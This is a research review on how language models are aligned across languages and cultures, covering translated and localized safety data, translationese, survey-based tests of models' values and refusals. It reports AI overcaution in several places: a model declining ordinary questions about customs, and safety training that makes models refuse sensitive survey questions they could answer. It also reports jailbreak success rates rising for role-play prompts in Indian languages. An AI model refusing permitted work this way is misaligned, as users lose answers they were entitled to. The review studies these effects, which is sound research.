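*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit from localization. The NVIDIA team used one model to pick out the English examples tied to a particular culture and another to adapt their names, places and customs. Google Translate then put all the examples into eight languages, and the team discarded any whose safety label changed after the example was translated back into English. A filter trained on this data averaged 82.78 on eight multilingual tests, compared with 81.69 for one trained on plain translations and 83.10 for PolyGuard,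 an earlier filter with about three times as much training data.

CultureGuard adapted its examples in English before translating them, and the team noticed that the model sometimes made only superficial changes or none. The Singaporean comments came from people writing about their own lives. Adapted data may be counted as local but lack most of what made those comments useful.

### The experiment that would decide

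Transfer from English has the strongest evidence of low cost. It can make a model much safer in languages that its safety training didn't cover, if the model already refuses harmful requests in English and can write the language. Its supporters have tested it mainly on translated prompts, so we don't know how well it handles local harms.

One argument for translated data is that a small amount can be enough, since MPO worked with 100 pairs per language. The case for local data is strongest for filters. For the models themselves, the evidence is mainly Cohere's finding that local prompts reduced both kinds of harm the most, and nobody seems to have repeated it at scale.

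MSafeTemp's templates would make a direct comparison fairly easy. A team could train copies of one model using the same frames, languages, number of examples and harmless look-alikes. One copy would get generic items, another would get local ones, and a third would get a different set of generic items, which would show how much any change of wording helps. A fourth would learn by self-distillation from the translated questions alone.

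The test should use new prompts that speakers write, covering both global and local harms and including some languages that none of the copies trained on. Speakers should also score the answers, with over-refusal, invalid replies and mathematics reported separately. If the copy with local items beats the two generic copies only on local harms, developers could use translation or self-distillation for most of their safety training and spend their money on local examples. If it does no better than the generic copies, translated data would be enough for this purpose, but it would still be unclear whether speakers' prompts add something that a model-written cultural card can't.

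## What translation does to wording and meaning

A model trained on translated data learns from the translator as well as from the original author. If the translator writes stiff Spanish or softens insults, the model learns to do the same.

Translationese is wording that marks a text as a translation even when it contains no mistakes. Papers on alignment data often cite the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of it in Swedish novels translated from English. For example, one prompt in *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), a Cohere experiment, is a question about whether someone in the UK can have a permanent job and a part-time job at the same time. The machine translation into Spanish reads *tener un trabajo permanente y un trabajo a tiempo parcial al mismo tiempo*. The grammar is fine, but the phrase follows the English closely and uses both *trabajo* and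 *tiempo* twice. A more natural version from the same experiment is *tener un trabajo fijo y otro a media jornada a la vez*, in which a permanent job is a "fixed" one and part-time is "half-day".

### Lost context, wrong register and broken tasks

A translator that sees a sentence on its own has to guess which sense of a word applies, as happened with "bleak", the name of a fish, in Aya's test questions. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 translated prompts from MultiJail in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers found notable problems in 11 percent, although native speakers were supposed to have done the original translations. For example, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a prompt about drugging a drink had become one about stealing it.

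Politeness, which an English source often leaves unspecified, can also affect meaning. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and replies "It is possible" to signal doubt. An American colleague reading a literal translation would think the report is on its way. In their study, GPT-4.5 translated five American workplace e-mails into Japanese with no guidance, with the recipient described as Japanese, or with an explanation of Japanese norms. Fifty native speakers rated the tone, and the team concluded that cultural guidance can improve cultural fit.

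Most training prompts have no named recipient, so developers set a default level of formality. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, told its human translators to use a formal or neutral register unless the context required otherwise. Mora and colleagues told their rewriting model to prefer an informal tone when in doubt. Either rule, applied to thousands of examples, could teach a model to address everyone the same way.

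Translation can also damage code and names, but developers can prevent most of this with instructions to the translation model. Some tasks stop working even when the translation is good. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) mention grammar correction in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*. If the translator turns an ungrammatical English sentence into correct Russian, the exercise has no errors left to fix.

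### When native data train a better model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether translated data produce a worse model. They took the examples that Aya's volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, which ranged from 423 in Russian to 3,944 in Chinese. They drew equal numbers of Aya's English examples and translated them with Google Translate or with Command R, a Cohere language model. They fine-tuned eight base models on one language and one kind of data at a time. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen1.5-7B.

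| Test | Origin of the questions | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exams, multiple choice (%) | Written in Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Questions about Russian articles (F1) | Written in Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (%) | Translated from English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| Open questions, GPT-4 as judge (50–250) | Translated from English | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |
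| General knowledge, multiple choice (%) | Translated from English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| School maths (%) | Translated from English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

Native data gave better results than translated data on the first four tests, but made little or no difference on the last two. A developer who used only those two would conclude that translation does almost no harm. Both cover subjects that English data cover equally well, and both have short, checkable answers that give a model little chance to write badly. Errors in the test questions don't seem to explain the small difference, since a professional translation of the general knowledge test gave nearly the same scores as a machine translation. Across the eight models, the advantage of native data on tests that require writing was larger for better models.

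The result for open questions is less certain than it looks in the table. When Cohere's Command R+ was the judge instead of GPT-4, native data had only a slight advantage, and only in the larger models. On open questions that people had written in the three languages, native data were no better with either judge, which is some evidence against the view that native tests reveal the difference.

To test whether translated training data did worse because of its wording or its content, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back. This keeps the native content but adds two rounds of translation errors. On one set of Chinese exams, models trained on the round-trip data scored higher than those trained on translated English data in all ten comparisons. With Google Translate, for example, the largest Qwen model scored 78.2 percent when trained on native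 data, 77.4 on round-trip data and 75.8 on translated English data. By this measure, translation errors caused about a third of the gap between native and translated data, and content caused the other two thirds. On the Russian test, models trained on round-trip data scored higher in only six of ten comparisons, perhaps because there were so few Russian examples.

Chen and colleagues report that gentler training closed the gap on the exams but not on tests that require writing. The translators and models they used date from early 2024 or before, so bad wording may do less harm now. A 2025 study by Enomoto, Kim and colleagues also suggests that translationese can distort comparisons. According to Mora and colleagues' summary, English instructions had no advantage over instructions in the user's language once the study controlled for translationese.

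### Rewriting translated prompts

Native examples are scarce, so Mora and colleagues tried to repair translated ones in 12 European languages: German, Spanish, Czech, Ukrainian, Greek, Hungarian, Slovak, Croatian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Basque and Welsh. For each language, they translated 10,000 English prompts from real users, then had Google's Gemma 3 rewrite the translations to make them more natural, better suited to the culture or more difficult. Tiny Aya's developers later adopted the same three kinds of rewriting.

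One English prompt asks how Thai ginger differs from regular ginger. In German, the naturalness rewrite changed "normal ginger" to "the ginger one normally knows". The cultural and difficulty rewrites both started from that version. The cultural rewrite changed the phrase to the ginger usually sold in shops "here". The difficulty rewrite asked for an essay of at least 500 words on botany, farming, cooking and medicine, with three scientific sources, two cookbooks or culinary articles, and a table.

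The team then used Gemma to answer all the prompts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each version, together with other instruction data. The last two columns of the table give the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-4.1, that each model won against the model trained on plain translations.

| Prompts | Prompt length (characters) | Answer length (characters) | General knowledge (%) | Local exams (%) | School maths (%) | Hard chat prompts won (%) | Creative writing won (%) |
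|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 406 | 2,451 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| Naturalness | 397 | 2,490 | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| Cultural | 470 | 2,352 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Difficulty | 1,936 | 5,322 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| Half cultural, half difficulty | 1,205 | 3,873 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 66.9 |

The naturalness rewrite made the wording slightly more varied. The cultural rewrite made prompts more predictable to a language model, a rough sign of fluency. The difficulty rewrite made prompts almost five times as long and raised their average quality score from 3.21 to 4.50, but it also made them more repetitive by adding similar constraints to many of them. These measures are partly circular because Gemma wrote the new prompts and scored their quality, and its pretrained version measured their predictability.

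The naturalness rewrite, which directly targets translationese, barely changed scores on knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on it won 63.8 percent of the creative writing comparisons. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, bad wording seems to matter most when the model has to write at length.

Changing the content produced the larger gains. Some of the benefit of the difficulty rewrite may come from its longer answers, which gave the model about twice as much text to learn from. Length can't explain the benefit of the cultural rewrite, because its answers were slightly shorter than those to the plain translations.

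The cultural rewrite also probably did not work by removing translation damage. None of the rewritten prompts were in English, yet the model's English mathematics score rose from 74.5 to 84.0 percent, about as much as the average across languages. The half-and-half model won 85 percent of the hard chat comparisons in English, more than in any of the 12 target languages. Rewriting may have made the prompts clearer or more useful in general, which is a good reason to do it but little evidence about the effects of translation.

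Human raters compared the half-and-half model with the translation-only model on 80 creative writing prompts in German and Spanish, and preferred the half-and-half model overall. When they preferred it, they complained most often about the grammar and fluency of the translation-only model's text.

The rewriting model, Gemma, can introduce its own problems in languages it handles less well. After the naturalness rewrite, the mathematics score fell from 35.0 to 29.5 percent in Welsh and from 29.5 to 26.5 percent in Basque. Nearly half the difficult Basque prompts are missing from the final data, probably because Gemma wrote them in another language and a filter removed them. Rewriting can also change the meaning in languages that Gemma handles well. In the Spanish question about two jobs, the cultural rewrite changed the permanent job to a full-time one.

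### Pairing translated answers with direct ones

The prompts are only half of the data. Mora and colleagues had a model write answers directly in each language, but many datasets contain translated answers too, and SFT on those teaches a model to imitate them. Preference training can instead mark them as examples to avoid. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, built such pairs from about 50,000 English prompts, translated into 22 languages:

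1. Command, a Cohere model that was best at English, answered the English prompt. The translation system NLLB then put the answer into the target language.
2. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered the translated prompt directly in the target language.
3. A reward model ranked the two answers.

The translated answer ranked lower in 91 percent of these pairs, so using them mostly trained the model to prefer directly written answers to translated ones.

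The team trained an Aya model with 8 billion parameters using DPO, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers to open questions with the original model's. After training on 50,000 English pairs, the new model won 43.3 percent of comparisons across 23 languages and lost 40.6 percent, with the rest tied. Spreading the same number of pairs over all 23 languages raised wins to 47.0 percent and reduced losses to 37.1 percent. With 230,000 pairs, wins rose to 50.2 percent, but losses rose slightly, to 39.0 percent. Scores on mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

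This is good evidence that preference data in many languages helps, but weak evidence that the pairing removed translationese. The main experiments have no comparison model trained on pairs of translated answers. Command R+ was also the stronger model outside English, so the reward model may have been ranking ability as much as naturalness. The best result, 54.4 percent wins against 35.8 percent losses, came from a different method, in which the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. That method needs only the prompts, so it did not use the translated answers directly.

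### Insults and threats in translation

A translator can soften harmful text, make it harsher or refuse to translate it. Refusal is the easiest to spot, and switching to Google Translate usually avoids it. A translation can become harsher when the translator takes a figure of speech literally. For example, "I could murder a curry" sounds alarming when translated word for word into a language without the idiom.

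Softening is harder to notice because the result reads well. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, tried to prevent it when translating online comments from Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They chose 20 sentences, half of them harmful, and collected translations from three models. Over three rounds, speakers picked the best version or wrote their own. Only two of the 20 final Malay translations came from a model, apparently because speakers often preferred colloquial spellings. The chosen translations served as examples in the prompt for GPT-4o mini, the best of the four translation models tested.

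The table compares two checks on the results. In the first, a program translated the 20 sentences back into Singlish and scored their similarity to the originals from 0 to 100. In the second, speakers rated meaning and tone from 1 to 5 for 200 machine translations and for the 20 that people had chosen.

| Language | Similarity after translating back | Machine translations, speakers' rating | Human-chosen translations, speakers' rating |
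|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Tamil translations scored highest on the automatic check but lowest with speakers, who found them too polite and emotionally flat. Filtering translated harmful data by back-translation may therefore miss such problems. However, only two people rated the Tamil, and they tended to give low marks.

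Even the human-chosen versions were softer than the originals. The volunteers who picked and wrote them came from public-sector organizations, and Ge and colleagues say the volunteers' sensitivity to harmful content made them stricter about what they would write. The *LionGuard 2* team, which includes some of the same people, had a similar experience when it dropped its Malay and Tamil translations. *Lost in Localization* (2025), on a Singaporean safety test, reports that most standard translators either clean up toxic text or get local slang wrong. For that test, experts chose among candidate translations or wrote new ones.

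Some harmful prompts also depend more on their exact form than others. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, translated 280 prompts into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada. Half were attacks that rely on tricks such as role-play, and half described harmful situations more plainly. Across three open models, the attack success rate averaged 4.7 percent in English, 6.1 in Hindi and about 22 in Gujarati. It rose most for the trick prompts, and for the smallest model it often passed 45 percent in Gujarati and Kannada. Bilingual students had corrected all the translations, so the rise reflects the models' behavior more than lost meaning.

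Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked in Kannada for help with a phishing e-mail, one model described the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. Shukla and colleagues report the same unclassified share, 56 percent, in English and Gujarati, although they treat such replies as a breakdown specific to Indian languages.

### What better translators can and can't fix

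Better translators remove most outright errors. Translation models can be instructed to leave code and names unchanged, and a second system can translate text that the first refuses. Translation now preserves the meaning of plainly worded harmful requests well. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, recent GPT models translated 296 requests into each of four lower-resource languages, and a separate model found the harmful intent intact in 93.6 to 100 percent of them. Slang and insults probably lose more of their meaning, especially in languages that the translation model writes poorly, and a model that checks the translations may miss the kind of softening that the Tamil speakers noticed.

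Register improves only if someone tells the translator who is speaking to whom. Rewriting can partly fix stiff wording, since even a simple rewrite made long texts more appealing, at least according to a model judge.

A good translation keeps the subject of the English prompt. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 perfectly translated prompts on which models' safety differed unusually widely from their safety in English. In 12 of them, the speakers found either a foreign concept, such as an American racial slur or the FBI, or a request that seemed less threatening or less specific in their own culture. A good translation also keeps the norms built into the English prompt.

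Repeating Chen and colleagues' round-trip design with current translators could show how much each kind of damage still matters. The experiment would use four training sets of equal size: prompts by native speakers, the same prompts translated into English and back, translated English prompts, and translated English prompts rewritten only for naturalness. The same model would write the training responses for all four sets. Comparing models trained on the first two sets would measure the damage from bad wording, and comparing those trained on the second and third would measure the damage from foreign content. The fourth set would show how much of the damage rewriting repairs. Speakers of each language would write the test questions and rate wording and usefulness separately, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The languages should include Welsh or Basque, where rewriting did the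 most harm.

Harmful text needs a separate test, in which bilingual speakers rate how offensive or dangerous each original and its translation are on the same scale. Ge and colleagues' single score for meaning and tone can't show whether a translation made an insult milder or harsher.

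## Whether English-language norms travel with the data

Some norms in English alignment data survive even a perfect translation. They can reach a model through the topics the examples cover, the assumptions in their answers, and the kinds of request those answers refuse. These norms could then affect the advice a woman in Cairo gets when she uses the model to plan a wedding.

A model trained on data with no questions about Egyptian weddings has to answer them from what it picked up in pretraining. If the data include wedding questions but every answer describes a white dress and a best man, the model learns to treat these as normal. When users simply ask what a wedding looks like, models tend to describe Western customs, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026).

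The data can also teach a model to decline questions about customs that it could answer well. In one task of *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 19.8 percent of the items. One typical reply recommended academic sources or cultural anthropologists instead. The other 20 models, including a larger Claude model, each declined at most 0.9 percent, so the cause is probably how Anthropic trained this particular model.

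Missing topics require new questions, foreign assumptions require new answers, and needless refusals require examples that show the model what it may discuss.

### How much of the training data touches on any culture

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere's research lab measured how much cultural content each stage of training contains. They used the company's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, task, country and type of cultural content. A request for help with a formal email to a boss in Korea has cultural content because office manners differ between countries, while an equation to solve has none. The table shows seven of the datasets.

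| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Items with cultural content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 1,510,000 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset | SFT, written by volunteers | 134,000 | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,000 | 50.3 |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with chatbots | 2,910,000 | 23.9 |

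Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across the stages, but the overall share rises from the instruction data (Dolci) to the preference data (UltraFeedback). Mathematics pulls Dolci's average down because it makes up 42 percent of the tagged items there and only 4 percent in UltraFeedback. The claim of a consistent decline therefore depends on comparing the datasets subject by subject. That comparison shows the share falling in seven of 11 subjects and rising in the other four, including the "general" category, which makes up a third of UltraFeedback.

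The drop after pretraining is much clearer, since it appears in all 11 subjects, but its size is less certain. The team deliberately drew its pretraining sample from 80 languages, so English makes up only about an eighth of it, far less than its share of the web. Command A also read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a dish. Almost any request for a translation counted as cultural, even one for a line from a fantasy story. Human annotators also often disagreed about the cultural tags. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

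A tag also shows only what a text is about. India was the most common country in the cultural items of both CulturaX and Dolci, but a question about India may come from an American tourist. Most of the cultural content was facts and passing references, with much less about values or how people treat one another.

Sahu and colleagues then tried two ways to make more use of the cultural content. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages and trained Tiny Aya on the resulting 3.1 million examples. In one experiment, they gave the finished model extra SFT on only the 475,000 examples with cultural content. Its score on NormAd, the test of social norms in 75 countries, rose by 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5.0.

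In the other experiment, they trained the unaligned base model on all 3.1 million examples and added the tags as text to the prompts and answers. An example about a Korean office might carry the label "Korea" and a label for social interaction. They left the tags off half of the prompts so that the model would also learn to work without them. The resulting model scored 73.4 percent on NormAd, compared with 65.4 percent for the same training without tags, and 6 points higher on a test of social bias. Its mathematics score was the same, and its score on everyday cultural knowledge was 1 point lower.

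The tags produced the 8-point gain only when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, they lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7 percent. The tags also named the subject, task and country, so the gain may not come from the cultural labels. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.2-point gain from extra cultural examples, because the finished model trained on those examples started at 70.8 percent and had less room to improve. All the cultural examples began as English prompts, which may be one reason training on them alone did so little.

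### How alignment changed models' opinions

Alignment with little cultural data could leave a model's opinions as they were after pretraining. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested this by comparing open models before and after alignment. They chose 245 international survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it.

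Every alignment method tested moved the models toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States before alignment, and 3.5 points closer to the United States afterwards. Its relative closeness to Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

Alignment also helped some English speakers more than others. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. Before alignment, Mistral got about 8 percent right whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. SFT added 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players.

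Preference training can strengthen such a lean by exaggerating the majority's view. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A, 40 percent prefer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. In the simplest version of DPO, with β at 1, the trained model would give A 60 percent of the time. Developers often set β to 0.1, which raises the 60-to-40 odds to the tenth power. A then becomes about 58 times as probable as B, so the model gives it 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and earlier reinforcement learning methods share this tendency. If most raters come from one country, a view common elsewhere can almost disappear.

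Ryan and colleagues also found that the reward model used to train Starling, an open chatbot, ranked 21 countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling itself did not adopt this ranking, probably because few of its training prompts asked for opinions about countries. This suggests that the preferences in alignment data affect a model mainly on the topics the prompts cover.

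Ryan and colleagues compared versions of 2023 models that developers had already released. They could not vary the data, so they can't say which examples caused the move toward American opinion.

### The answer behind a refusal

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the researchers argue that a model often knows local opinion but refuses to express it, an effect they call the alignment veto. They gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they estimated the answer it would otherwise have given:

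1. A question asks for a number, such as 1 for "strongly agree" or 4 for "strongly disagree". The model starts to write "I cannot answer that."
2. Before it writes "I", the model gives every possible first token a probability, including small ones for the valid answers. Suppose it gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1, 2, 6 and 1 percent.
3. The researchers ignore all other tokens and rescale these four so that they add up to 100. The result is 10, 20, 60 and 10 percent.
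4. They take the average, which is 2.7. If the average person in the country answered 3.0, the error is 0.3 on a scale that is three points long. The score is therefore 1 − 0.1, or 0.9.

In a check of the method on questions that the models did answer, the most probable option matched the actual answer 92.5 percent of the time.

The main result comes from only 29 questions, on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and equality between men and women. On these questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models with some alignment training.

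A gap of 0.028 is small, and it doesn't hold for sensitive topics in general. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions that three models picked out, the gap in average scores was zero, though the hidden answers were still somewhat closer to the full spread of human answers. Relabelling the answer options with letters, or reversing their order, changed a single question's score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. These changes went in both directions, so they may partly cancel out, but 29 questions are too few for much cancelling.

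The hidden answers may also score well without reflecting knowledge of a country. An uncertain model spreads its probability over several options, so its average lands near the middle of the scale, which is often close to a country's average. If a model's hidden answers for Jordan reflected knowledge of Jordanian opinion, they should fit Jordan better than other countries. Zahraei and colleagues checked this and found only a weak effect in most models.

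Mislabelled refusals don't seem to explain the result. Human reviewers read 500 replies labelled as refusals and found that 27 percent contained an answer, for example after a long disclaimer. When the researchers excluded replies of this kind, the gap between hidden and free answers grew slightly. Strengthening or weakening an internal signal linked to refusal also changed whether a model refused, which supports the idea that whether a model refuses is separate from what it knows.

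Refusals on the 29 questions grew during alignment. The table follows Ai2's open model OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Score of the answers given (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

The base model's non-answers probably reflect trouble with the format more than caution. From SFT onward, refusals almost quadrupled, while the remaining answers became no less accurate. But training doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and fitted the sensitive survey answers best.

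Refusals on the sensitive questions fell from 24.1 to 17.6 percent when testers asked the model how an average person from the country would respond, instead of telling it to imagine being that person.

Asking in the local language (Arabic, Persian or Turkish) instead of English made the fit worse, lowering scores by 0.05 on average. The drop was smallest in Arabic. In Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. The researchers can't tell how much of the loss comes from weaker knowledge of the culture and how much from weaker command of the language.

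One study found that refusals were most common for Palestine, although the models' answers matched Palestinian opinion best. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that each model refused politically sensitive prompts about equally often, whichever country they concerned. The two studies used different prompts, so refusal rates may differ between countries on some topics and not on others.

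### The dispute over survey tests

Most of this evidence compares models' answers with those of survey respondents. The most commonly used survey, the World Values Survey, began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and has covered more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). The popular ten-question version, which Agarwal and colleagues used on Indian models, covers happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, among other subjects. Researchers use a model's answers to place it on a map of values, then infer its cultural leanings from the nearest countries.

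*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested how stable these positions are. The study asked 12 models the ten questions in English with 30 introductions, some neutral, some friendly and some combative, and repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, it added the variation between repeats to the variation between introductions, then divided the sum by the variation between models. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 between repeats and 1.0 between introductions, and the models' averages vary by 1.2, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect.

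The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. The general lean remained, since all ten models the researchers could place were in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster. The finding that no Indian model came close to India on both axes needs the same caution, although Agarwal and colleagues don't rely on the map alone.

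Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the Western lean reflects the test, a short set of English questions, more than the training data. One piece of evidence is AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic that did not move toward Arab values. But AceGPT refused the question about national pride, so the researchers could not place it on the map without filling in a middle value for the missing answer. That put it near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They present this placement as an illustration and don't endorse it.

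They also asked no questions in Arabic or Chinese, so they can't show that the English wording causes the lean. Zahraei and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the language would not reveal hidden Arab values, since their models matched local opinion less closely in Arabic.

Refusals also distort the map. Llama 3.1 declined the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 introductions. Cultures differ sharply on these topics, so a cautious model may refuse the questions that would help place it on the map.

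How researchers pick a model's answer matters as much as how they ask. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares four models with survey respondents on 143 questions. When Mistral reasoned before answering and many answers were sampled, its average squared distance from American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When only its single most probable output was used, the distance was 0.188, almost three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

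Libovický also found that a model can match people's average answers without reproducing the correlations between their views. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setting where Mistral best matched American averages, the correlations between its answers differed from Americans' far more than any two countries' correlations differed from each other.

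*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing a model with survey statistics is the wrong way to assess its cultural alignment. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), models trained on survey answers matched respondents better but became less diverse, which supports the warning in *From Surveys to Narratives* about this kind of training.

### Debate statements instead of survey questions

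Another way to test a model's values is to ask it about issues that people argue over. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) took 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned," and used six cultural dimensions developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. One of these, power distance, measures how far people accept unequal power. Agreeing with a ban on unpaid internships counts toward low power distance.

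GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 tended to agree with the ban, while China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 tended to disagree. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where their developers work, and the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. But this comparison uses only the statements on which the groups disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. Across all relevant statements, DeepSeek scored about as low on power distance as the American models. The same four models also decided which dimension each statement measured and how to score it, although human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the sampled decisions about relevance.

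Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire built on Hofstede's cultural dimensions and compared the results with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States. Two of these were DeepSeek models, which were further from China than from any other country. When told to answer as French people, all eight models answered more like Americans than like the French.

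The two studies tested different versions of DeepSeek, and Luther and Brown did not include Qwen. Even so, the claim that Chinese models hold Chinese values seems to depend heavily on Qwen and on which statements the researchers counted.

### Missing knowledge, suppressed knowledge or a faulty test

One of Zahraei and colleagues' questions is whether university is more important for a boy than for a girl. Jordanians' average answer was 3.0, or "disagree". A version of OLMo refused to answer as a Jordanian but chose 3 when asked how an average Jordanian would respond. The refusal seems to have hidden information the model had learned about Jordan, but a model without that information might also choose 3 because disagreeing is the respectable answer.

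A tester could start by asking the same question about a country where most people agree. If the model still chooses 3, it is probably giving a stock answer. The tester could then reword the question, reverse the scale and repeat the test several times. The table lists possible explanations for different results.

| Result | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for most countries, in every wording and language, even before alignment | Missing knowledge | More local text and examples |
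| Right for each country when asked about other people, but refused in the first person | Suppressed knowledge | Fewer refusals of such questions in the training data |
| Changes with the wording, scale or repetition | Faulty test | Better questions, and more of them |

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared models that refuse because they lack knowledge with models that refuse for safety reasons, and found different patterns in their final layers. With an open model, a tester could also check which pattern a refusal about Jordan resembles. The study used 213 closely matched sets of prompts, so its method may be less reliable on ambiguous questions about values.

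People should answer the reworded questions too. If Jordanians also change their answers when the wording or the order of the options changes, the model's instability is partly due to the questions. The test would need several hundred sensitive questions rather than 29, and speakers in each country should help choose them, because the topics that American safety training treats as risky may not include some that are sensitive in Amman. OLMo would be a good first model to test, since Ai2 has released a version from each stage of its training.

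## Whether generated data caricature the cultures they describe

Generated data can avoid American norms and still misrepresent the people they are meant to serve. Suppose a developer tells a model to write a comment about health as a Moroccan woman. The prompt describes the writer only by nationality and sex, so these tend to shape the model's comment more than they would shape a real Moroccan woman's, which might be about her knee.

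Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two further reasons to expect exaggeration. First, people rarely state their group when they write about health or football, so training text seldom links members' own words to the group's name. The phrase "a Moroccan woman" appears mostly in text about Moroccan women, much of it by outsiders. Second, the training objective rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This argument is weaker, because a model that learned perfectly would express a view held by 30 percent of writers about 30 percent of the time. Preference training is a likelier cause, since it can lead a model to almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

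### Stereotype, flattening and marking

Generated text can misrepresent a group in three ways. Stereotyping attaches a wrong or loaded trait to the group, for example by making Jewish characters bankers. Flattening leaves out the variety within a group, as when a model gives a hundred Moroccan characters the same opinion. Marking presents some cultures as unusual and others as the default, for example by calling dinner in Algiers "traditional Algerian cuisine" but giving dinner in Ohio no such label.

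These faults need different tests. A reader can spot a stereotype in a single story, but can detect flattening only across many texts, each of which may be accurate, and marking only by comparing countries.

### What tests found in 2023 and 2024

The early tests used models that are now several generations old. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined caricature as text that makes a persona recognizable by exaggerating its typical features. They had GPT-4 write online comments as 15 personas, one of them simply "a person", on 30 pairs of general and specific topics. They generated 100 comments for each combination and measured caricature in two steps:

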